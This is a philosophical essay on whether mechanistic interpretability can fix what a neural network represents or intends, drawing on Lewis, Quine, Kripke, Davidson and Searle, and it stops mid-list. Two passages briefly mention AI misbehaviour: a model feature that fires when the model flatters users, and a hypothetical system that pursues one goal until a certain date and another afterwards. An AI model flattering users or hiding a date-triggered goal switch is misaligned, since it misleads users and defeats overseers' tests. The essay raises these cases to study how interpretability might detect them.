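# Whether a Mechanistic Description Can Fix What an AI System Represents or Intends

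## What it would mean for a mechanism to fix content

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain the behaviour of neural networks by examining their internal workings. They usually go beyond describing the arithmetic and report that a network represents a city, plans a rhyme or has a goal. In doing so, they take a position on an old philosophical question about intentionality, which is the property of being about something (a wider notion than intending to act). The question is whether a third-person description, one that any observer could check without appeal to how things seem to the system, can settle what a state is about. Some philosophers argue that no physical description could. Others argue that the right physical facts do, but disagree about which facts those are. Neural networks make a good test case because an engineer can record every number in one, and nobody can do the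 equivalent for a brain.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model might do it in one step, if it had seen enough similar sentences in training to memorise the ending. Both routes produce the same output, so the researchers examined the model's internal computation to find out which one it used.

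A language model of this kind splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms them using the network's weights. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. An *activation* is a list that the network computes at one layer while processing an input.

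A single neuron, or entry in the list, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or components in the space of possible activations that they treat as single units of meaning. A direction is a fixed pattern across many entries, and a feature is active to the extent that the current activation contains the pattern. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the original but has 30 million components, few of them active at any one time. They named the components by looking at passages of text that activate them, and sorted related ones into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

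The connections between these groups suggested that the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which together with the "capital" features favour the output "Austin". The researchers tested this by *intervention*, which means changing an internal state and observing what changes downstream. When they suppressed the Dallas group, activity in the Texas group fell, the group that favours naming a capital changed little, and the model produced the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the say-a-capital group, the model finished the sentence with something that was not a capital. In the most telling test, they used a matching prompt about Oakland to identify the California features that took the place of the Texas ones. When they suppressed the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places,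 though the researchers sometimes had to activate the substitute features more strongly when the place was not a U.S. state.

The other common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher would collect activations from sentences about Texas and from other sentences, then train the classifier to tell them apart. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about whether a sentence concerns Texas, but the network may not use that information. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a standard complaint that correlations are easy to find, and recommends backing up a probe with interventions. The Dallas experiment does well by this standard because it included interventions.

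The swap has limits as evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found that a "shortcut" runs alongside the two-step route, so the model can also get from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas". They also say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features come from the imitation, which does not reproduce the original model perfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the manipulated features belong to the transcoder, even though the original model outputs "Sacramento". They grant that a bad imitation would tend to predict effects that fail to appear, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. That seems right. The swap is good evidence that something in the original model plays a causal role between "Dallas" and "Austin".

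The researchers label these features *Texas* because of the texts that activate them and the outputs they cause. Chalmers observes that most philosophical theories of content appeal to one or both of these, under the names of information and use. But the swap would presumably have come out the same way if the features had stood for the word "Texas", or for whichever place has Austin as its capital. The experiment alone can't establish whether information and use together are enough to choose between a place and its name.

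### Vehicle, content and attitude

A representation has a *vehicle* and a *content*. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, here a pattern of activation. The content is what the vehicle is about, or what it says is the case, which here is Texas if the label is right. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the layout of the territory is their content. Interpretability researchers tend to use one word for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay written for them, collects examples from two influential interpretability papers in which "features" are sometimes parts of the network that weights connect and sometimes properties of an input, such as a dog's snout or the colour red in a picture.

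The confusion matters because the one word covers two research questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish which contents a model represents from which parts of the model carry them (the vehicles). A researcher can make a great deal of progress on vehicles while leaving contents vague. The Dallas experiment provides stronger evidence about vehicles than about contents. It locates a group of components and shows what influences them and what they influence. The word "Texas" is a human reader's summary of these findings, and Lindsey and colleagues themselves call some of their labels very rough interpretations.

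Even a correct label would leave most of the interesting facts open. "Texas" is a concept, and only propositions, such as that Dallas is in Texas, can be true or false. Chalmers imagines an interpretability tool showing that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and the list of active concepts would look much the same in both cases.

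Identifying a proposition is still not enough, since a system can stand in different relations to the same one. Belief, desire and intention are *propositional attitudes*, states made up of an attitude and a content. Williams and colleagues give the example that believing a house is on fire differs from intending that it be on fire. In Chalmers's example, an AI system might represent that lenders often deny loans to members of some demographic group. As a belief, this could be accurate and even help correct the injustice, but as a goal it would lead to injustice. A system can also merely suppose a proposition to see what would follow from it. So to credit Claude 3.5 Haiku with the belief that Dallas is in Texas, a researcher needs more than an active Texas feature. She also needs evidence that the model combines the two concepts in the right way and treats the result as true rather than merely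 entertaining it.

Some features may have no content of this sort. Chalmers discusses one that Anthropic researchers had labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. A person can flatter without having the concept of flattery, and the feature may likewise mark a trait of the model's behaviour rather than something the model represents. Researchers cannot distinguish these two possibilities just by choosing a label that fits the examples.

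Many people doubt that a language model has beliefs or desires. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a notion of generalised attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. But establishing what a system represents in this sense does not automatically establish what it believes in the sense that applies to people. Chalmers also suggests that attitudes active at a given moment would show up in a network's activations, while standing ones (a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France) would be in the weights. A record of activations alone would therefore miss much of what a system could be said to believe.

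### The problem of Karl

The general problem predates current AI systems. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks readers to imagine that they know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: the mass and charge of every particle in him, how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, his physical history, and which of these facts depend causally on which. They know nothing about his mind. They must work out from the physical facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis was asking about the relation between these two sets of facts, "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how we get to know people in practice.

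The physical facts are not enough on their own, so Lewis adds six constraining principles, which he takes from the common-sense understanding of persons. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter ascribes to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires, including understandable mistakes, that she would have had given his evidence and upbringing. The Rationalization Principle requires that the ascribed beliefs and desires give Karl good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, for example, it must have been a good thing by his lights for his arm to go up. The remaining principles link his attitudes to his speech and require his language to follow reasonably simple rules. A correct interpretation satisfies the principles or strikes the best balance among them.

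It is an open question how well principles about persons apply to a language model, which has training data rather than an upbringing like Karl's. Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI systems may differ a good deal from ours, but he thinks one principle will still apply: a system that desires something tends to do what it believes will bring it about. He thinks this will hold because the principle is part of what belief and desire are.

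Donald Davidson, from whom Lewis took the phrase "radical interpretation", gave his interpreter much less to work with. Davidson's interpreter is like a visitor to an unknown country who notices, for instance, that someone says "es regnet" when it is raining. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson wrote that the evidence must be available to a person who does not understand the language, and cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Chalmers sums this up as interpretation from behaviour alone. That is slightly inaccurate, because Davidson's official data include which sentences the speaker holds true, and, as Byrne points out in *Interpretivism*, holding a sentence true is already an attitude. But Davidson's interpreter still does not examine the speaker's internal workings. If such an interpreter saw Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "Austin",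 they could not tell from the answer whether the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

Chalmers adds a third starting point, in which the given facts are computational. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment. He leaves out much that Lewis would have included, such as the voltages in the chips, because he assumes that two machines running the same computation in the same circumstances have the same attitudes. This makes the problem more practical, since engineers can get nearly all of these facts about a network, while nobody will ever have the data about Karl that Lewis's thought experiment requires. A solution might take the form of what Chalmers calls a thought log, with entries such as a goal of winning this game of chess, followed by a judgement, at 80 per cent confidence,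 that moving the queen will achieve it. He expects the work to take decades. The main thing missing is a theory of which computational facts determine which attitudes.

### Three readings of "fix"

All three versions of the problem assume that the given facts fix the rest, to the extent that anything does. This assumption can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest sense of "fix" is *supervenience*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another if no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. In the entry's example, a perfect forger copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the microphysical facts about the canvas. But El Greco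 did not paint the copy, so the property of having been painted by him does not supervene on those facts. Lewis makes the corresponding claim about minds, that two Karls who are physically exactly alike cannot differ in what they believe, desire or mean.

A stronger claim is that an ideal reasoner, with unlimited memory and patience, could *deduce* the contents from the description. Lewis illustrates his own problem with such a reasoner, a "mighty knower" who uses the constraining principles to get from the physical facts to the mental ones. The remaining claim, *reduction*, is that content is nothing over and above the facts described. Temperature is the usual model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* uses it to explain the physicalism of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: anyone who knows the average kinetic energy of a body's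 molecules knows all there is to know about how hot it is.

An example from physics shows that supervenience can hold where deduction and reduction both fail. By the Wiedemann–Franz law, a metal's electrical conductivity varies with its thermal conductivity, so two metals at the same temperature cannot differ in how well they conduct electricity without differing in how well they conduct heat. But someone who knew only a metal's thermal conductivity could not deduce its electrical conductivity without the law, which physicists had to discover by measurement. Electrical conductivity also does not reduce to thermal conductivity. The dependence runs in both directions, so if it amounted to reduction, each property would be nothing over and above the other.

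Content might be related to mechanism in the same way, through a law of nature that ties certain patterns of activation to certain contents. Duplicate networks would then always share their contents, but nobody could derive a content from a pattern without knowing the law, and the content would exist in addition to the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, just about everyone, including Cartesian dualists, accepts some version of the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical. They disagree about whether mental differences without physical ones would break only the laws of nature or would be impossible in any world.

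Even the strongest "cannot" does not guarantee that anyone could do the deduction. A computer program and its input together determine whether the program ever stops, and few would say that its stopping is anything over and above its steps, but no general procedure gives the answer for every program. Chalmers mentions this as a possible limit on interpretation, since some of a system's attitudes might depend on facts of that kind. Philosophers have also wanted supervenience without strict laws or reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and the Explanatory Primacy of the Physical*, Davidson combined supervenience with the thesis that the only strict laws are physical ones, which leaves no exceptionless law for inferring a belief from a brain state. Byrne observes that interpretivism, on which a subject's attitudes are exactly those an ideal interpreter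 would ascribe, would provide supervenience without reduction, because the interpreter's own beliefs remain part of the account.

Supervenience is also weaker than it sounds because it allows *indeterminacy*, where the facts are compatible with several conflicting contents and nothing else settles which is correct. As Lewis recognized, if two interpretations of Karl are equally correct, they are equally correct for his duplicate, so the two Karls still do not differ. Similarly, every copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku could share a state that is no more about Texas than about the word "Texas". A description *fixes* content, in the sense an interpretability researcher needs, if no two different contents are equally compatible with the facts it describes. Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy is unavoidable when no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But he openly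 took it on faith that two perfect interpretations could not disagree about someone's beliefs and desires, and said that a proof to the contrary would only convince him that some constraint was still missing.

These claims are not equally important in practice. Someone who wants to know whether a system has a dangerous goal needs the question to have a single answer and needs some way to find it. They don't need reduction, because a dependable law linking patterns to goals would be enough, just as an engineer can use a table of thermal conductivities to work out electrical ones.

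### The network alone and the network in its world

Whether the facts fix content also depends on which facts the description includes. A narrow description of a network covers its weights, activations and causal structure. A wide one adds how the network was trained, on what data, and how its inputs and outputs relate to the world. Whether El Greco painted a canvas is a fact about its history rather than its pigment. Externalists hold that content likewise depends on facts outside the network, so two networks with identical weights and activations could represent different things.

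Lewis later thought his own description of Karl had been too narrow. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) he considers a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. A unit made with a defect can still enter that state, but the state no longer plays its normal role, and someone who examined only that unit would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis thinks the defective machine still has the number in its register, because being in that state counts as having the number there for calculators of its kind. If he is right, a complete description of one machine alone can leave out something that fixes what its states mean. It can also be hard to say which kind a thing belongs to, and Lewis admits that hard cases may have no answer. Language models seem likely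 to produce such cases, since developers often retrain a model for a special purpose, and it is not obvious whether the result is a defective member of the old kind or a normal member of a new one.

Lewis did not think that all content depends on a subject's surroundings, however. He discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's character Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. Pierre might have been the same in his head but in different surroundings, where the city he had heard of was Bristol, and his belief would then have been about Bristol. Lewis concludes that ordinary reports of belief combine facts about psychology with facts about geography, and that an interpretation of Pierre should record only the part that guides his behaviour, which is the same in both situations. A narrow description of a network might fix the part that guides its behaviour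 and still leave open which city its states are about.

In practice, interpretability researchers use more than a network's weights and activations. People named the components in the Dallas experiment by looking at the passages that activate them, and those people could read English and knew where Dallas is. The network receives a sequence of code numbers for tokens. An investigator who had the weights, the activations and the code numbers, but didn't know which number stands for which word, could trace the same two-step route and carry out the same swap. She would have found the vehicle, but would need other grounds for saying that it represents Texas.

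## Arguments that physical facts leave content undetermined

An investigator who knows a network's tokens only by their code numbers is in much the same position as the linguist in W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), who is trying to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". Further trials confirm that people assent to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and dissent when there isn't one, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the locals would have assented on the same occasions if the word applied to undetached rabbit parts or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, because these are present whenever a rabbit is. She can try asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she must first decide which local expression means "the same as", and a different decision there can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded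 that conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

Quine's linguist works from speakers' responses to what they see and hear, so anyone who thinks that meanings are in the head can reply that her evidence leaves out the facts that determine meaning. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an argument that goes beyond Quine's by blocking this reply. It allows the defender of meaning to cite any fact, including facts about private experience. Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's rather than his own. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* observes that Kripke was inclined to call it the most radical and original sceptical problem in philosophy to date, while also comparing it to the work of Quine and several others.

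### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (For any real person there is some number that plays this role.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5 if she wanted to go on using "plus" as before. He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that Kripke defines like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57;
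x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic asks what made it true that Jones's word "plus" stood for addition. He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and he grants that Jones remembers everything she has ever done and thought. Her past answers didn't make it true, because the two functions always agree on numbers below 57. Kripke has no doubt that the sceptic's suggestion that she meant the other function is false, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, if it is false then some fact about Jones must make it false.

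Jones may say that she learned a general method rather than a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except when one of the original heaps held 57 marbles or more, in which case the result is 5. If she explains "count" by some simpler instruction, he can reinterpret that instruction too. A mental image doesn't help, because she could apply it in more than one way. If there was no fact about what she meant in the past, there can't be one about what she means now, or about what anyone means by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", but it is hard to say where the argument goes wrong.

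### What Jones would have said

The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, nobody had asked Jones for 68 + 57, but she would have said 125 if they had, and on this view her meaning addition consisted in that disposition. Much depends on whether the reply works because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), its general form covers both causal or informational theories of content and theories on which content depends on a state's role in thought. These theories are versions of the two ideas, information and use, behind the label *Texas* in the Dallas experiment.

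Kripke makes three objections. One is that Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she is not disposed to give any answer for their sum. The sceptic can therefore define a function that matches addition for every pair of numbers she could handle in her lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this function skaddition, and all her dispositions fit it as well as they fit addition.

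People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. He has made a mistake in addition. But if he means whatever function his answers fit, then he means some other function and has computed it correctly.

Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition determines only what Jones *will* answer, whereas what she means by "plus" should determine what she *ought* to answer. He thought that almost all objections to the dispositional account reduce to this one, but it is also the most disputed. Philosophers such as Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi deny that meaning something by a word creates an obligation. Most philosophers accept that if Jones means addition, 125 is the correct answer and 5 isn't, and the objections from finitude and error require only this.

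A defender can try to deal with finitude by idealising, and say that Jones would give the sum if she had enough time and memory. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would do if her brain were stuffed with the extra matter this would require. She might go mad, or start answering in line with a quus-like rule. The defender could stipulate that she would use the extra capacity to carry out her intention to add, but that assumes the fact he was looking for.

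The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange in which Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in a similar way. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, while Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world chess champion.

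Jared Warren focuses on error instead. On his account, Jones means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she faces more questions. A situation is "normal" if she is clear-headed (not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover). The encyclopedia objects that a Jones who meant some quus-like function, but kept getting it wrong by giving the sum, would meet the same condition, and that Warren could exclude her only by building what she means into the definition of "normal". This objection seems too quick, because it assumes that such a Jones is possible. Warren proposes that to mean addition just is to have this disposition, and if he is right, there could be no such Jones. It is a separate question whether Jones has any such disposition for numbers too long for her to read.

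### Naturalness and agreement

Lewis suggested a different solution in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He concedes that the facts about use fit both functions, but argues that quaddition is the worse candidate because it is less natural. Adding is the same operation however large the numbers are, while "quadding is worse by a disjunction". If one principle for interpreting Jones is that her words stand for the most natural things that fit her use of them, then she means addition. By a natural property, Lewis means one that marks a real similarity among things, such as having unit charge, however anyone describes them. Naturalness can't depend on description, because someone who had grown up with quus could define addition as the function that agrees with quus for small numbers and differs after that, and would find addition the odd one.

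Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke had already considered the related idea that Jones means the simplest function that fits her answers. According to *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016), he replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Lewis's naturalness avoids the second problem because it doesn't depend on people, though Burgess can respond to it only with disbelief. Another objection is that Jones knows what she means without first working out which function is most natural. This is a problem for a theory of human self-knowledge, but it matters less if the question is only which facts fix a network's content.

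Interpretability researchers rely on something similar whenever they label a component "addition" without considering quaddition. They would usually treat simplicity as evidence about what the component does. Lewis makes the stronger claim that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

The solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about Jones. People may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and talking this way helps them know, for instance, whether they can rely on a grocer to hand over five apples. Because other people can correct Jones, what is right can now differ from what seems right to her. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, so even if everyone agrees on every sum that anyone could ever work out, they may all be adding or all be skadding. Kripke could accept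 this, because he doesn't offer agreement as the missing fact. But then his solution explains only when people may *say* that Jones means addition, not what makes it true. The conditions for saying it are also rules, and the sceptic can ask what determines that people are following these rules rather than some deviant variant.

### Machines that break down

Kripke extended his argument from Jones to machines, even though being able to open a machine and see what it does might seem to settle the matter. He did so in a long footnote to the book and in lectures in 1984, and Burgess bases his account on a transcript of one of the lectures. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, just as two different machines can run the same program. For functionalism to work, something must determine which program a physical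 object is running.

An ideal machine with unlimited memory, running a program for multiplication, would give the product of any two numbers. Every real device has limited memory, sometimes malfunctions, and eventually breaks down for good, so the answers it actually gives also fit what Burgess calls *nultiplication*, a function that gives the product of numbers below some enormous N and zero for anything larger. The obvious response is that the device *would* give the product if nothing went wrong. Kripke answers that "going wrong" means failing to do what the device should be doing, and that physics contains no such notion. A device malfunctions only relative to a program, so an output of zero for two huge numbers is an error if the device should be multiplying but correct if it should be nultiplying.

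The designers' intentions determine what program a pocket calculator runs. An object that fell from the sky would have no designers, and Burgess says the human brain is in the same position because no god has revealed what program he meant it to run.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a small addition to the standard account of computing would remove the circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, examines the reply through Stabler's example, a conductor that passes on as many voltage pulses as it receives. Stabler says the conductor computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. His definition of computing requires a way of reading the device's physical states as inputs and outputs. It also requires physical laws to guarantee that, in certain circumstances, the device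 will produce the right outputs if it satisfies conditions of normal operation for long enough.

Now suppose that the conductor passes on nothing when it receives more than ten pulses. Ramos-Díaz argues that it could be a limited device for computing identity, or a device that works perfectly and computes *quidentity*, which returns small numbers unchanged and gives zero for larger ones. He agrees with Jeff Buechner, who objected in 2011 that Stabler cannot say which operation is normal without already assuming which function the device computes.

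The charge of circularity is fair if "normal" means "as intended". But an engineer could state the conditions physically, for example by giving a range of temperatures and requiring that the conductor stay in one piece. Internal structure is also relevant, since a device with a counter and a switch that cuts it off after the tenth pulse differs physically from a plain conductor that overheats. The sceptic can still call the plain conductor a device for quidentity, but for some deviant rules he would have to suppose a purpose that nothing about the mechanism suggests. So a mechanism can count against some functions that behaviour alone leaves open. It can't exclude all of them, because every physical device has limits and no physical fact makes those limits defects.

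### A network that adds modulo 113

All these examples involve numbers beyond a system's reach or answers that might be mistakes, but content can also be undetermined when a system always answers correctly. In an early study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, totals start again from zero at 113, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 = 17. They found that the network converts numbers into positions on circles and adds them by combining rotations.

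What follows is an illustration and not one of their findings. The network has a token for each number from 0 to 112. Choose any k from 1 to 112, and read token n as standing for k × n (modulo 113) instead of n. With k = 2, tokens 3, 5 and 8 stand for 6, 10 and 16. On the original reading the network computed 3 + 5 = 8, and on the new one it computes 6 + 10 = 16, which is also right. Sums that wrap round work too. Tokens 60 and 70 produce token 17, and on the new reading these stand for 7, 27 and 34. In general,

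k × a + k × b = k × (a + b) (modulo 113),

so every true sum stays true. Because 113 is prime, no two tokens ever end up standing for the same number. That makes 112 readings, and the only token on which they agree is token 0.

The internal mechanism doesn't choose among them. Suppose that, on the original reading, some component moves 14 steps round a circle of 113 steps for each unit of the input. With k = 2, each token stands for twice as much as before, so the same component moves 7 steps per unit. The weights, the activations and the effects of every intervention are exactly what they were, and only the description of them has changed. The mechanism does rule out a great deal, though. There are more than 10¹⁸⁴ ways to pair off 113 tokens with 113 numbers, and all but 112 of them would make the network get sums wrong. (This counts only readings on which it adds. Someone could also take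 the tokens to stand for rotations.)

Lewis's tie-breaker works quite well against quus but doesn't help here, because all 112 readings ascribe the same function to the network and differ only in which token stands for which number. Matching the tokens' code numbers does not make k = 1 the simplest reading, because the software uses those numbers only to look up rows of weights, and the programmers could have stored the rows in a different order without affecting the computation.

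Facts outside the network could settle the matter. Nanda and colleagues used the token with code number 3 for the number three, which favours k = 1. Connecting the inputs to a device that counts marbles, so that three marbles produced token 3, would also favour k = 1. If six marbles produced token 3, k = 2 would be the better reading. These facts relate the tokens to things other than tokens. The sums in the training data aren't enough on their own, since they remain true when someone relabels them. Kripke's sceptic would ask what fixes the content of the designers' intentions. Someone willing to take those intentions for granted has an answer for this network, although there are also more general theorems about how many descriptions one network can fit.

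### A Kripkean test for language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the plus and quus argument to how researchers evaluate language models. They argue that because training gives a model only a finite history of use, a good benchmark score, even on unfamiliar examples, doesn't establish that the model has acquired the general rule. They propose testing whether a model can form an abstract rule and go on applying it.

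One of their experiments used 214 school arithmetic problems, each paired with a second problem that had the same structure but a different story and quantities. They asked each model to write a formula for the first problem and then apply it to the second. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, solved 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the second problems directly, and 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formulas. With a wider range of quantities, the formula scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems, and applied it correctly in 181 cases with the ordinary quantities but in only 90 with the extended ones.

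In another experiment, they gave the models an explicit procedure for adding one digit at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it had carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. It got 39 per cent of the 35-digit sums right.

The experiments are good evidence that a model can give a correct answer without following the rule it was asked to follow. Lindsey and colleagues had a similar reason for looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of trusting the answer "Austin". But the results bear less directly on Kripke's problem, which is about what makes an answer correct, not how often anyone gives it. Barman and colleagues found that models which add almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on fail badly on longer numbers, and they say that the plus and quus problem predicts this. It doesn't, because a model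 that never made a mistake would still fit infinitely many quus-like functions, and a model that fails on long sums might mean addition and be bad at it, as people are. To count its answers as failures, the researchers must already have decided that the rule was addition. The models they discuss are also open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest current systems, so the percentages are weak evidence of what those systems can do.

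### Ross on determinate thought

Most people who discuss Kripke's argument hope to find the missing fact or to do without it. James Ross instead used similar considerations in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992) to argue that some thinking is not a physical process. When a person adds, squares a number or infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", he argued, she does precisely that, and not something else that happens to give the same results in the cases that come up. He held that no physical process is determinate in this way, because it always fits incompatible functions that give different results in cases it never reaches. Ramos-Díaz argues along the same lines that humans have capacities for logic and mathematics that go beyond anything matter can do.

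A physicalist could deny that anyone ever thinks determinately. Ross found this unacceptable because it would mean that nobody has ever really added two numbers or drawn a valid inference. Ramos-Díaz adds that the denial undermines itself, since anyone who argues for it relies on the difference between valid and invalid reasoning.

I think the weaker step is the one from the failure of physical facts to the success of non-physical ones.

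Kripke's sceptic allows facts of any kind, physical or not, as candidates for what determines meaning. He considers whether meaning addition is a distinctive experience, and objects that no such experience would help Jones work out that he should answer 125. He also considers whether it is a primitive state, one that can't be reduced to anything else. Kripke admits that this proposal may be irrefutable but calls it desperate, because it doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many questions. Ross therefore can't apply the argument to brains but exempt minds, unless he explains what enables a non-physical process to pick out addition. Some philosophers say that consciousness supplies what physical facts lack.

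A primitive state can still depend on the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers can accept that meaning supervenes on other facts while holding that nobody will ever explain it in more basic terms. Boghossian denies that meaning supervenes on other facts, arguing that finite dispositions cannot determine a meaning.

### Davidson on laws

Davidson argued for a more modest conclusion in "Mental Events" (1970), that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. An interpreter ascribes beliefs and desires to a person as a whole pattern, adjusting it to keep the person reasonably consistent and rational. Physics has no counterpart to this standard. If a man's later remarks make more sense if he never held the belief he seemed to hold yesterday, the interpreter will revise yesterday's ascription, even though nobody has learned anything new about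 yesterday's brain state. A strict law tying the belief to a brain state would leave no room for such revisions. Davidson linked this freedom to revise partly to Quine's indeterminacy of translation. Interpretivists go further and make the standard of rationality part of what it is to have a belief.

Davidson thought that every mental event is a physical event, so his argument doesn't separate content from the physical world. He also allowed for rough generalisations that have exceptions, so an interpretability researcher could accept his argument and still use a probe that is right 99 times out of 100.

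### Brains and dangerous goals

Brains are finite, wear out and make systematic mistakes, so the arguments from Quine and Kripke apply to them as much as to networks. If the arguments are a reason to deny that a language model's states have content, they are equally a reason to deny that a person's do, unless one adds, as Ross does, that people have something non-physical. Many philosophers would reply that people do mean addition by "plus", so if people are physical, some physical facts must be enough to fix what they mean. This reply gives physicalists a good reason to think the arguments go wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show where, or show interpretability researchers which physical facts fix content.

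How much the indeterminacy matters depends on whether the rival interpretations predict different behavior in situations that could arise. A system that aims to protect people will never behave differently from one that aims to protect people unless there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them, so nobody needs to know which of the two they have. It does matter whether a system will pursue one goal until a certain date and another afterwards, because the date will arrive. The system's mechanism may contain something that responds to dates, and an intervention could reveal it. Tests that only cover earlier dates leave open whether the goal will change, but this is due to a lack of evidence. The arguments of Quine and Kripke don't show that the question has no answer.

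These arguments show that a researcher who has found the component that responds to dates, and has worked out everything it causes, still relies on some principle to determine which causal facts make it a representation of a date.

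## Arguments that content depends on a first-person point of view

The philosopher John Searle argued that causal facts can never make a component represent anything unless consciousness is also involved. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He later made a more general argument, which applies to brains as well as programs. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he claimed that an unconscious state can have content only if it is accessible to consciousness in principle, which he called the *connection principle*.

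### Wanting water and wanting H2O

The argument starts by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A thirsty person literally wants water, and her desire is about water however anyone describes her. Searle calls this *intrinsic* intentionality. A gardener who says that a drooping plant wants water is only describing the plant as if it had a desire, which is *as-if* intentionality. Searle thinks that giving up the distinction would make everything mental, because people can describe anything as if it had a mind when it suits their purposes.

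He also holds that a state with intrinsic intentionality always presents its object in a particular way, which he calls the state's *aspectual shape*. Water is H2O, but someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. Similarly, Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does.

The version of the argument in Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) has seven steps. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, discusses most of them. In outline, they are:

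1. Intrinsic intentionality differs from as-if intentionality, and only the intrinsic kind is genuinely mental.
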